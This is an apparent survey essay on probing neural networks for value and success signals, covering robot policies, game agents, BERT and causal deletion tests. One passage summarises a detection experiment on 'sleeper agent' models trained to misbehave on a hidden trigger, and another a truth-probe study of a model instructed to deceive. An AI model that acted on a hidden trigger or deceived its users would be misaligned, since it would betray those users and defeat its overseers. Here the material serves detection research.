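The raw-input control is easy to misread. Features computed from an input cannot contain more information about success than the input does, so a powerful enough predictor with enough data could do at least as well from pixels. When a simple probe does better on features than on pixels, the network has made the information easier to extract. The difference between how much information is present and how easy it is to extract is also behind a long-running disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Many researchers favour linear probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there.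 Newer work supports caution about complex probes, including a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm the researcher chooses.

A probe can be accurate even when its features come from an unrelated encoder. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own features or those of another model given the same question. On mathematics, the other models' features worked as well as the model's own. On factual questions, this was true for two of the three models tested. A probe that appears to measure a model's confidence may therefore be measuring how hard the question is.

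But the models were both right or both wrong on roughly 75 to 80% of questions, so another model's features might predict a model's correctness only because they predict that other model's own correctness. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that only one of the two models got right. Among these, a model's own features had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which grew in later layers, but still had none on mathematics. They interpret the factual advantage as a sign of each model's own memory retrieval. All the probes did much worse when only one model was right, so information specific to a model seems to be a modest part of what a correctness probe usually detects.

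### Why controls can't show use

These controls all compare probe scores, which depend on the features and the labels but not on what the policy does with the features. None of them can therefore rule out that the policy makes no use of the information.

The toy network's output layer ignores feature v because its weight on v is 0. Changing that weight to 1 makes the policy respond to v, but doesn't change the features or labels in a fixed set of recorded runs. The readout and every control in the table therefore get the same scores as before, so we can't use those scores to determine whether the policy uses v.

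A probe that fails a control may still read something the policy uses. The policy might rely on a shortcut such as elapsed time, and question difficulty can affect a model's answers even if every other model encodes it too. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that information is absent because a probe is inaccurate, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

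Some evidence suggests that networks are more likely to use information that is easy to decode from their features. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that networks' predictions were more consistent with a property when it was easier to extract. An easily decoded value signal is therefore a better candidate for further testing. To find out whether a particular policy uses the signal, though, researchers have to intervene. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the information a probe reads and measures how behaviour changes.

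### Time, difficulty and visible progress

Value targets are especially exposed to shortcuts, and elapsed time is the most obvious. In a successful run, the discounted target that Zhang and colleagues used depends only on how many steps remain. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes on robot policies to predict the fraction of the run remaining. Within one successful run, both targets order the frames by time, so a probe that tracked only elapsed time would also produce a readout that climbs steadily towards success. The progress study compares its probes with shuffled-label versions at several sizes, which can rule out memorisation but not reliance on elapsed time.

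Task difficulty can inflate scores even more. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that a language-model agent attempts ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 failure–success pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties between runs of the same task, which count half. Its AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because every run gets the same score.

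The same happens at full scale. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUC of 0.945 overall but 0.500 within tasks, which is chance. In the team's main datasets, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUC compared different tasks or different models.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the features of two open models after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, every kind of early predictor, including these probes, had an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.55. For one of the models, the test could reliably detect only AUCs above about 0.55, so a weak early signal may exist. In the coding-agent data, the AUC of a predictor based on the visible record of the run rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, which suggests that some information about a run's outcome appears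 only later.

Conversely, a signal can work within each run but not between runs. Truong studied small networks during training and measured how they responded to a temporary change in the training settings. Fifteen statistics of a network predicted its response relative to the average for its own run. They also seemed to help find networks from different runs that would respond alike, improving by 16.1% on using only the size of the weights and the training loss. Truong then built placebo statistics that kept the fitted relationship with those two measures and shuffled everything else between runs. The placebo did at least as well 30% of the time. A similar placebo for a value readout would keep the part of the readout that task and elapsed time can predict and shuffle the rest.

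Visible progress, such as a plate near its target, is harder to classify because it is a legitimate reason to expect success. It becomes a shortcut only if we interpret the readout as the policy's own estimate of its chances, since an image network unrelated to the policy could detect the plate's position just as well. A sharper test would compare scenes in which the plate is equally close to its target but the grasp is firm in one and slipping in the other.

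### When prediction is enough

Defenders of probes reply that many applications need only a good prediction. Barez and colleagues, who otherwise criticise causal claims based on probes, cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger appears. The researchers recorded the model's features for pairs of prompts that asked the same question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and answered it yes in one and no in the other. They took the average difference between the two as a direction, and by scoring new inputs along it they detected triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

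An accurate readout is useful when the test of its accuracy matches the decision it will inform. Someone choosing which tasks to give an agent can benefit from a readout of difficulty, even if it contains no information about individual runs. In replays with a fixed budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that allocating effort by task solved more tasks than stopping runs that seemed likely to fail. Stopping runs began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A monitor with a high overall score could have a within-task AUC far below that range.

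Acting on a prediction can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a critic predicted failures well on recorded runs but lowered the success rate when it was used to intervene, because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. A readout of task difficulty or elapsed time doesn't help in choosing between actions, because both are the same for every option.

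A preference readout that tracks only the tasks' topics may still predict a policy's choices very well, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show what the policy prefers or why it acted.

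## Reading success from frozen robot and game-playing policies

Zhang and colleagues studied vision-language-action policies, which are robot networks trained by imitation, like the one described at the start. They measured how well readouts predict success, repeated the test with the task and elapsed time held fixed, and then used a readout to help choose a robot's actions.

### How well the readouts predict

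Each readout is the ridge regression described earlier, with a target that is 0 throughout a failed run and rises to 1 at the end of a successful one. The results are given as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where v is the target, v̂ the prediction and v̄ the average target. A perfect readout has an R² of 1. Predicting the average for every frame gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

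Zhang and colleagues split the data in two ways. The demonstration split tests a readout on new runs of tasks that also appear in its fitting data, while the task split tests it on tasks that are not in that data. The table gives the best layer for each network on LIBERO-Goal.

| Source of the features | Demonstration split | Task split |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
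| DINOv2, an image encoder | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, an image encoder | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0, a robot policy | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the run completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Identity of the task | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The study lists the fraction of the run completed and the fraction remaining as separate baselines. The second is 1 minus the first, so a linear readout gets the same score from both. Neither measures elapsed time, so they are a weak test of whether the readout uses it as a shortcut.

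Success was much harder to predict on unfamiliar tasks in other benchmarks. On RobotWin, another set of simulated robot tasks, readouts of Pi0.5 had an R² of 0.83 to 0.87 on the demonstration split but −0.78 to −0.93 on the task split, which is worse than guessing the average for every frame. Predictions that are too high or too low throughout a new task can be enough to make R² negative, but these readouts also ranked frames poorly, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.18. On a third benchmark, CALVIN-D, OpenVLA's R² fell from 0.30 to 0.04.

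On RobotWin, the readouts seem to have learned what success looks like in particular tasks. A readout of a policy's general estimate of how well a run is going should also work on new tasks. Failure detectors have transferred better than these readouts. Those in *SAFE* had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on unseen tasks, although they only had to separate failed runs from successful ones. In *CalVLA* (2026), outcome probes on frozen OpenVLA features had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on validation runs.

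### Image encoders that never controlled a robot

DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP learned to match images with text. Neither has controlled a robot, yet their task-split scores are about 93% of Pi0.5's. Even a random projection, with no learning, reaches 71% of Pi0.5's score. The comparison may also favour the policies slightly, because Zhang and colleagues could choose the best of several layers for each policy but list only one set of features for each image encoder.

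Most of what the readouts detect therefore seems to be visible in the scene, and any capable image network makes it easy to extract. Pi0.5 may still use this information, but the readout's accuracy is not evidence that Pi0.5 evaluates its own chances of success, because a readout also works on DINOv2, an image network that takes no actions.

On the task split, Pi0.5's best features came from its vision encoder, which processes the camera images separately from the instruction. A readout of those features has no access to the instruction, so its R² of 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks must come from something that accompanies success across many goals, perhaps a gripper holding an object rather than hovering beside it.

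Some evidence suggests that robot training adds to the signal. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probes on four networks predicted the fraction of a run remaining. One network was PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which Pi0 and Pi0.5 are built, and the other three were versions of those policies. The probes could read progress from all four, but did clearly better on the robot-trained networks.

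A more direct way to measure what a policy adds would be to subtract what the image encoder already predicts. Liao and Cao (2026) did something similar for memory in *Present but Not Remembered*. Some robot policies receive the previous camera frame as well as the current one, and a probe could predict the previous scene from the features of Octo, a small policy, with an R² of 0.39. Liao and Cao then removed the part of the previous scene that the current frame could predict and fitted the probe to the remainder. The best R² over 81 probe configurations was 0.02, so nearly all of what the probe had predicted about the previous scene was also in the current frame. The equivalent test for value would be to predict success from DINOv2 and then check whether Pi0.5's features explain any of the remaining error. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

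Pi0's score of 0.07 is odd. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features specialised for generating actions may lose information about outcomes. But Pi0 does worse than a random projection, and probes on its features have worked in other studies. In the progress study, a fine-tuned Pi0 was about as readable as Pi0.5. In *SAFE*, detectors using Pi0's features had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73 on unseen tasks, though the variation among ten sampled gripper commands did slightly better, at 0.75, without any probe. These studies used different tasks and targets, so they don't directly contradict the low score. Still, a problem with the version of Pi0 or how the team extracted its features seems at least as likely as a real loss of information.

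### Same task, same moment

To rule out task difficulty and elapsed time as shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and timestep whose targets differed by at least 0.20. The readout gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the frame with the higher target. Some pairs contain one frame from a successful run and one from a failed run, but a pair can also come from a fast success and a slow one. For example, at step 100, a run that finishes after 120 steps has a target of 0.83, and one that finishes after 150 steps has a target of 0.61.

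The main Pi0.5 readout ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Across ten versions of the test, which used two layers and several random seeds, accuracy averaged 92.2% and was never lower than 89.6%. Task identity and elapsed time can't explain the accuracy, because both are equal within each pair.

With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50.1%. The shuffle randomly swaps which frame of a pair counts as the better one, so any scoring rule would get about 50%, including a perfect one or one that relied entirely on a shortcut. The shuffle can reveal a biased evaluation, but it doesn't show how well a simpler predictor would have done.

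An image encoder such as DINOv2 would have been a more useful comparison. Two frames from the same moment of the same task can look very different, with the plate nearly at its target in one and untouched in the other. DINOv2 might therefore order such pairs almost as well as Pi0.5, but the study gives matched-pair results only for Pi0.5. The pairs also come from only three tasks, and the study doesn't state whether they were limited to runs held out from fitting.

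### Changing the instruction

A readout of the robot's chance of success should depend on the goal. If the plate is nearly at its target, the score should be high when the instruction is to push the plate and lower when it is to open a drawer. Zhang and colleagues therefore swapped the instruction and kept the image the same. As expected, the vision encoder's features did not change.

Features from later in the network, after the instruction has entered, did change, and so did the readout's score. But it didn't reliably favour the correct instruction. The original goal scored higher in 53.7% of 14,080 pairs for one readout and in 45.5% of pairs for another fitted with a different random seed. The average hides large differences between tasks:

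| Task | Average change in score with the correct instruction | Pairs where the correct instruction scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | +1.24 | 91% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | +0.92 | 81% |
| Push the plate | −0.15 | 41% |
| Open the middle drawer | −1.07 | 16% |
| Open the top drawer | −1.40 | 9% |

The training target always lies between 0 and 1, so several of these shifts are larger than its whole range. Mismatched images and instructions probably took the readout well outside the conditions in which it was fitted. The pattern is roughly what we would see if the readout added a fixed bonus or penalty for each instruction, regardless of the image. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the language goal affects the readout and that the readout is not a calibrated reward model.

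The readout in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* had the opposite problem. It predicted progress with an R² of 0.95, but its predictions hardly changed when the researchers named a different object in the instruction. They then retrained a probe at a later layer, using mismatched instructions labelled as no progress. This probe's predictions did change with the instruction, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

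The policy itself was no more sensitive to language. When the researchers told it to pick up a different fruit in the same scene, it reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. A readout that ignores the instruction may therefore describe this policy's behaviour better than one that takes it into account, even though it estimates success at the stated task less accurately.

### Letting the readout choose actions

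The selection experiment used Pi0.5 and three tasks on which it often failed. The robot acted in short bursts, and before each one the selector went through these steps:

1. Pi0.5 generates 16 candidate action sequences, and the selector keeps the first five actions of each.
2. For each candidate, the simulator starts from the current situation and plays the five actions. It records whether they complete the task, how much reward they earn and what the cameras show afterwards.
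3. Pi0.5 processes the new images, and the readout scores the resulting features.
4. If any candidates completed the task, the selector picks the one among them with the highest readout score. If none did, it normalises the rewards and the readout scores across the 16 candidates and picks the one with the highest sum of the two.
5. The simulator returns to the starting situation, and the robot carries out the chosen five actions.

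One baseline, random selection, also generated 16 candidates but picked one regardless of its result. The other, greedy decoding, carried out the policy's usual output.

| Task | Attempts per method | Greedy | Random | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Middle drawer | 150 | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

Random selection is the fairer baseline, because it chooses from the same candidates as the selector. On push-plate, the selector beat greedy decoding by 17.7 points, and random selection accounts for 7 of them. Neither the remaining 10.7 points (p = 0.003) nor the 8-point gain on the wine rack (p = 0.026) is likely to be chance.

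The selector did barely better than random selection on the drawer task, although an earlier trial of 50 attempts had shown a 16-point improvement. The study's other small trials may be unreliable too. The plate and rack results look more reliable because the team ran extra attempts on those two tasks. If the totals above include the first round, as their sizes suggest, the selector succeeded in 133 of 300 later attempts, compared with 99 of 300 for random selection.

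### How much of the gain comes from the readout?

The selector also had information on which candidates would complete the task and how much reward each would earn. Neither baseline used simulated success or reward, so no comparison in the study isolates the readout's contribution.

Checking for success could help a lot by itself. Suppose that near the end of an attempt, each of 16 candidates has an independent 5% chance of completing the task within five actions. Random selection would succeed 5% of the time. A selector that only checks for success would find a successful candidate with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and if it found none, it could try again at the next burst.

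The reward may have contributed less. *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, assumes a sparse reward that only indicates whether the robot has reached the goal. Zhang and colleagues don't specify their reward, but if they used this one, all candidates would tie on reward whenever none succeeded, and the readout alone would decide. Most choices early in an attempt would then depend on the readout. They didn't include a baseline selector that takes a successful candidate if there is one and otherwise picks at random. Any advantage of the full selector over that baseline would come from the readout.

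The team also trained a scorer to imitate the selector's choices without running the simulator. It succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at opening the top drawer, compared with 35 for random selection, but at the middle drawer it succeeded in 23 of 50, compared with 25 for random selection. On RobotWin it ranked pairs of candidates correctly 52% of the time. Because its training examples already reflected simulated success, even a clear gain would not have isolated the original readout's effect.

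Pi0.5's low success rate on these tasks also needs explaining. Hugging Face's documentation page *LIBERO* gives Pi0.5 an average of 98.0% over the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, both in its own reproduction and in the original developers' results. The greedy success rates in the table would limit that average to about 80%, even if the policy never failed on the other seven tasks. Something about the setup apparently made the policy weaker than usual, and the selector may have been partly making up for that.

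The experiment doesn't quite show what Zhang and colleagues conclude, that the frozen features contain "a value-like signal the policy itself does not fully exploit". The readout scored simulator images of what would happen after each candidate. Pi0.5 had only the current image when it generated the candidates, so it could not have used those scores. To show that the policy overlooked information it already had, a readout would need to rank the candidates from the features available before any of them was tried.

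The offline predictions and matched pairs support the most modest of the three claims set out earlier, that success is decodable, mainly for tasks similar to those in the fitting data. The selection experiment gives some support to the claim that an outside selector can use the readout, but the simulator's own information may explain part or all of the gain. No stage tests whether the policy uses the signal, because the team never changed Pi0.5's features while it was choosing an action.

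### Looking for value in Pong

Agents trained by reinforcement learning might seem more promising, since their training uses value estimates. In a post on the forum LessWrong that they describe as an initial exploration, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for state value in agents that play two-player Pong. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. They expected that the actor would probably need to represent value internally to choose its moves, though in principle it only needs to rank them.

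They wanted to find value without telling the probe what value was. Their starting point was contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction in the features satisfying a logical constraint, with no labels to fit. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If s is a moment in the game as one player sees it and s′ is the same moment from the opponent's side, a value readout should satisfy

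v(s) + v(s′) = 0

The team penalised probes that broke this rule. A probe could satisfy the rule by scoring every moment as 0, so they added a second penalty to prevent that.

In the critic's late layers, the method had some success at finding directions that resembled value. In the actor, it found directions that tracked which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features satisfy the constraint because a ball on one player's side is on the opponent's far side, so a score of +1 becomes −1 when the viewpoint changes. The constraint therefore doesn't separate value from anything else that flips with the viewpoint. Adjusting the second penalty didn't help much, and the team never thoroughly tested a normalisation step meant to remove such features.

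A supervised probe did better. Dumas and colleagues used the critic's output as the label and could predict it from the actor's features, but they judged the predictions by watching them alongside the game and did not measure the probe's accuracy. The critic was also a poor source of labels, because its output was about even for most positions until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could match much of that output using only the ball's position, which the actor has to track anyway. One commenter proposed a better test, using artificial frames in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance. A readout of expected reward should change with the size of the miss even when the ball is in the same place.

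### Plans, beliefs and chess concepts

In 2025 and 2026, researchers probing game-playing networks have mostly looked for things other than value. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers trained probes to predict where the agent will move and which way it will push each box, and compared them with probes that were given only the board.

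*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to reading out value. It probed a transformer for poker equity, a player's expected share of the pot. Equity depends on cards the player can't see, so it is less obvious from the input than a ball's position. Probes with a hidden layer did better overall than linear ones, so it is unclear how much of the calculation the probe itself did.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a comparison that helps with that problem. The researchers probed language models playing strategic games and trained a linear baseline on the visible facts of each game. The baseline predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because that strategy is a simple count of past moves. The game's equilibrium and the opponent's type are more complicated functions of the visible facts, which a linear baseline can't compute. The researchers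 take the probe's success on these as evidence that the language model computed them. A similar baseline for Pong would be easy to fit to the positions of the ball and paddles.

A chess study gives the clearest example of accurate probes missing what determines a move. Maia-2 is a network that predicts the moves human players of a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They fitted linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, while changing only the rating. The probes' average accuracy stayed at about 96% at every rating, while the network's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999.

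The steady probe scores are partly to be expected, since the network receives the same board each time. But when Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, accuracy in the lowest rating band rose to 82.8%. The features at low ratings therefore contained enough information to find the better move.

These probes tested for concepts, and a value readout might behave differently. But Maia-2's original output layer is the same at every rating, so the rating must change the features in a way that switches the model's choice from the best move to a blunder. The accuracy of 172 probes barely reflected that change.

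## Removing or replacing what a readout reads

If a policy uses the information that a readout detects, deleting it from the features should change the policy's actions in a way the experimenter can predict, and deleting an equal amount of something else should not. For a linear readout with weights w, the simplest deletion is a projection:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

Afterwards w·h′ is 0 for every input, so the readout always gives the same score. The rest of the network then runs on h′, with the input unchanged.

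Correlated features can make this test misleading too. In the toy network described earlier, the policy uses feature u and ignores feature v. If the two are perfectly correlated, with the same scale and an average of 0, projecting out the readout's direction sets both to 0. The choices become random, but only because u is gone. An experimenter therefore needs to know what the projection removed as well as how behaviour changed.

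### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a language network from 2018 that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another direction. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from the features.
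2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the remaining features to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

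| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
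| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected phrase boundaries much more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet deleting the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. With only six properties, nothing but a very strong correlation would stand out, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a network can carry information it doesn't use at that point.

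The random control becomes less informative as the deletion grows. BERT's feature vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and a random deletion of that size is nearly as destructive as the targeted one. Elazar and colleagues also tried restoring the deleted property by attaching the correct label to the remaining features and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical role, so the grammatical-role deletion had removed other useful information too.

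The kind of error BERT made is stronger evidence that it used part of speech than the fall in accuracy is. In a version of the experiment that hid the target word, deleting part-of-speech information led BERT to predict nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belong, such as "rotate" for "and". BERT predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the deletion. These errors are predictable if BERT used part of speech, whereas general damage could have produced any kind of mistake.

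Deleting information about phrase boundaries from the last layer was harmless, but with the target word hidden, deleting it from layers 5 to 7 reduced accuracy somewhat. BERT may therefore use this information in earlier layers and only retain it afterwards. A value readout fitted to a policy's last layers could likewise miss that the policy used value earlier.

### Complete and selective changes

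A deletion can fail by leaving some of the information behind or by taking other information with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. Completeness is how fully an intervention removes or replaces the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.)

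Canby and colleagues also worked with BERT, which had to choose the right form of a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". They trained separate validation probes for both properties, on data that had played no part in designing the interventions, and ran them before and after each intervention. If d is the distance between two sets of probabilities, half the sum of the absolute differences, then for a property with k possible values

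completeness of a deletion = 1 − [k/(k−1)] · d(probe's prediction, equal probabilities)

completeness of a replacement = 1 − d(probe's prediction, certainty in the new value)

selectivity = 1 − d(prediction before, prediction after)/m

where m is the largest distance possible from the original prediction. Suppose that after a deletion, the validation probe still gives an 80% probability that the subject is singular. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a measure of reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 0.52 here.

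The table shows each method's last-layer scores at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced AlterRep, which uses the same series of probes as iterative projection but pushes the features to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of projecting them onto it. FGSM follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, an approach that the AlterRep paper had criticised as powerful but less controllable. FGSM's low selectivity supports that criticism. But the gradient methods were the most reliable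 in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable only in the last three.

Replacement can also produce evidence that deletion can't. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and at most settings AlterRep reduced this almost to zero. If BERT had only lost the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, it would have got about half the verbs right by chance. Getting nearly all of them wrong means that BERT was using the grammatical number the experimenters had put in.

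Canby and colleagues suspect that deletion is flawed in principle. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but every subject in English has a grammatical number, so features with the number deleted match no real input. The validation probes' training data also lacked such features, which may have lowered the completeness scores.

The same difficulty applies to value. A robot has some prospects, good or bad, in every situation, so replacing features from a failing attempt with features from a promising one makes more sense than deleting the estimate. Selectivity would also be harder to establish, because the experimenters checked only one other property, and a success readout probably overlaps with many, such as the distance to the target, the firmness of the grasp and the time elapsed.

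### When another copy survives

Removing only some copies of a value estimate can hide the fact that a policy uses it. Suppose a robot stores its estimate of success in two places and continues a grasp as long as either copy is above 0.3. If both copies are at 0.6, setting one to 0 has no effect because the other is still above the threshold, but setting both to 0 makes the robot give up. An experimenter who deleted one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use its estimate.

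Networks can also recover information that an experimenter deletes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The projection used for deletion removes what a linear probe can read, but later layers can recover the property from nonlinear traces. Deleting the property from more places removes it more completely but also causes more unintended damage.

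Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example of how the places where a network uses information can differ from the places where that information can be decoded. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. The network cuts the image into patches and keeps a feature vector for each patch, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image.

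They paired an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy from which they had erased B. In the middle layers, moving A's vector from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Since A is the same in both images, its vector must have carried some information about the rest of the scene. But linear probes could not accurately read the total from object vectors at those layers. In the final layers, the probes read the total with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping the vectors no longer affected the answer.

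Probes read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Part of this follows from the design, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so what the object vectors contain after the last layer can't affect the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing the count from the object vectors into the CLS token, which would overwrite a swapped value. The object vectors would then hold another copy of the count that survives the swap. The negative result in the middle layers therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses the count stored there.

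The study covers one small network and 20 pairs of images. Its probes were linear, so the middle layers may contain the count in a form the probes couldn't detect. Swapping a whole vector transfers everything in it, and the transferred information was incomplete. When the original image had four objects and the altered copy had one, swapping in the vectors for the rectangle and any two squares never brought the answer back to 4.

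Researchers who build value readouts usually choose the layer where the readout predicts best, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robot policies. In the counting network, that method would have selected the object vectors of the last layers, where the information has no effect.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Even at the right layer, a probe's direction can combine information the policy uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. The model was instructed to deceive and had to answer True or False to factual statements. A linear probe on layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

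They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is one of 16,384 directions and f_i is how strongly it is active. Each direction counts as one feature in this study. The team ranked the features in two ways:

probe alignment = |w·d_i|

model sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f_i|, where M = score(True) − score(False)

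One ranking orders features by how much the probe's output would change if the feature became slightly more active, and the other by how much the model's preference between its two answers would change. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

The team then subtracted selected features from the model's activations and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features near the top of both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test, where the team ranked features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. Deleting shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and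 1.0% for random ones.

To check that the deletions had not broken the model, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it still answered True or False, and it always did. They call this coherence, but a model that answered False to everything would also pass. More reassuringly, the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference, because the shared features made up only 5.7% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 13.9% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

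In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The team argue that removing evidence that a statement is true should have this effect, but so should removing a feature that merely favours the word "True". The model's factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies that about four in five changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. That suggests the effect depends on whether the statement is true, though those may also have been the answers for which True and False were closest in probability.

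The probe had found a direction that the model uses, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Projecting out the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. Deleting 16 features that the team chose by both alignment and activity changed 17.6%, and it also shifted the probe's output more than deleting any other set. Deleting the features that ranked highest for model sensitivity alone changed only 5.4%. So neither the probe's weights nor the model's local sensitivity predicted the effects of deletion well.

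The team left out a second probe, fitted by logistic regression, because its weights were too unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever penalty they put on large weights, but changing the penalty replaced most of its 30 most important features. A value readout fitted with ridge regression could have the same problem, so it is risky to identify "value features" by the size of their weights.

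### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did use weights to pick out such features and then deleted them. Their policy is a language model solving a problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. State value is therefore the chance that the model answers correctly if it continues from that text.

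They fitted a readout with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Training minimised the squares of

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

for each step, with γ almost equal to 1, and at the end compared the last prediction with the actual reward. This enforces the consistency between steps that the robot readouts of Zhang and colleagues lacked. Then they ranked the coordinates of the feature vector by the total size of the weights leading from each one into the hidden layer. The readout predicted success about as well from the top 1% of coordinates as from all of them. They call these coordinates "value neurons", by analogy with neurons in the brain that respond to the value of a stimulus.

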